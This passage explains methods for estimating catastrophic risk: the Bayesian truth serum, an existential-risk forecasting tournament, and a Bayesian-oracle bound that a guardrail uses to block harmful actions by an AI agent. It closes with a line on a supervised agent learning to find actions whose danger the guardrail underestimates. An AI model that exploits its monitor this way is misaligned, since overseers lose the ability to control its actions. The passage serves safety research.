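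The experiment shows that people work harder for such a prize and do not drift from the truth on ordinary questions. But everyone could look up recent figures, and the participating superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes. When no outcome will ever be observed, only the members' habits keep the reference panel's estimates close to the truth.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring penalizes people who honestly report a minority view. The psychologist Dražen Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, to avoid this. Respondents choose an answer and predict what share of the others will choose each answer. They earn points for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted, and for predicting the shares well.

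Suppose a survey asks biologists whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Nearly all predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Choosing "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 points, while choosing "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. "No" scores worse, even though most biologists chose it, because it was less popular than predicted. The biologists also earn points for predicting the shares, calculated with the log score.

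Respondents can expect to score higher by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A biologist who privately believes "yes" will expect more yes answers than a colleague who believes "no", and will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than respondents predict on average. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions for this. There must be very many respondents who share the same prior beliefs, so that they differ only in what they have since observed. The organiser doesn't need to know those prior beliefs.

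Even then, honesty is only one of the stable outcomes. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, they would earn the same points as they would for answering honestly. Strangers taking a survey are unlikely to coordinate in this way. A more practical limit is that the serum rewards sincere opinions even when they are wrong. If the whole profession has overlooked a way of growing the virus, its members' sincere answers will reflect that mistake.

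### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to catastrophic harm was a tournament held from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The organisers therefore offered prizes for persuasive arguments, for forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing other people's answers under reciprocal scoring (listed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*).

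Experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Reciprocal scoring helps least in this situation, because when each group thinks the other is mistaken, the report that scores best depends on which group supplies the median.

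Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two camps' accuracy on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Overall, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups beat members of the public but not two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the AI progress that occurred.

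| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' probabilities. That greatly overstates the evidence, because all four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Being right about the speed of AI progress also doesn't guarantee being right about whether it will kill anyone, which depends as well on what people do with the technology and how well they control it.

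Across all participants, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. With only 38 questions, many of them about slow trends, each person's accuracy score depends a lot on luck, which would hide a weak relationship. More questions settle in 2030, but so far short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%, and the difference matters a great deal when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

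### A bound on the probability of harm

A safety system may not need the exact probability of harm if it can show that the probability is below some limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such a limit for an AI agent that proposes one action at a time. The system keeps a list of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each one as data arrive. Each theory implies a probability that the proposed action causes harm.

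| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 1.7%. But only one theory is true, and if it is C, the average is far too low. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest chance of harm among the theories that are still credible. The system goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total. With α at 5%, it keeps A and B (B holds 8/98, or about 8%) and drops C, so the highest chance of harm is 5%. With α at 1%, it also keeps C, and the highest chance rises to 60%. A system that blocks every action above 10% would therefore allow this one with α at 5% and block it with α at 1%.

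By the theorem, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the real chance of harm never exceeds the limit, however long the system runs. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's probability, which never rises on average as data arrive because the true theory tends to predict the data at least as well as its rivals. A positive number that does not rise on average has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value, and the theory stays on the list.

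The required α depends on that starting probability. If the true theory began with 1% and the developer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.05%. If it began with one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million at the same accepted risk, and the system will have to consider very strange theories. If the true theory was never on the list, the guarantee does not apply. When the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, a simpler limit eventually holds without any α, but the theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

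The theorem does not require anyone to have observed harm, which makes it attractive for unprecedented dangers. But if two theories agree about everything the system will observe and disagree only about a harm that nobody can see, data cannot change their relative probabilities. Bengio and colleagues discuss a case of this kind, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when someone records it. They propose keeping α small enough that both theories stay on the list. The protection then comes from caution built in at the start, which evidence cannot reduce.

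The experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high. With a small α, the system rejected almost every lever, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the player often died. Values in between gave results similar to those from the simple average. The simulation met three conditions that don't hold for an AI agent working on the open internet: there were at most 1,024 theories, the true one was always among them, and the computer could calculate their probabilities exactly.

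Even an exact limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with the number of actions. If every pull of a lever has an independent 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. An agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of serious harm, has a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the forecaster that such a guardrail needs. This "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the observed data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. When another AI proposed an action, the system would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. To avoid forecasts that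 influence what they predict, it could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

This is a research plan whose central components do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the starting assumptions, and more computation can bring the system closer to it. More computing power would not correct a mistaken starting assumption about a harm that never appears in the data. The guardrail would also learn little from its own decisions, because when it blocks an action, no one can observe whether that action would have caused harm. And the agent it supervises might learn to find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, a problem the 2024 paper leaves open.
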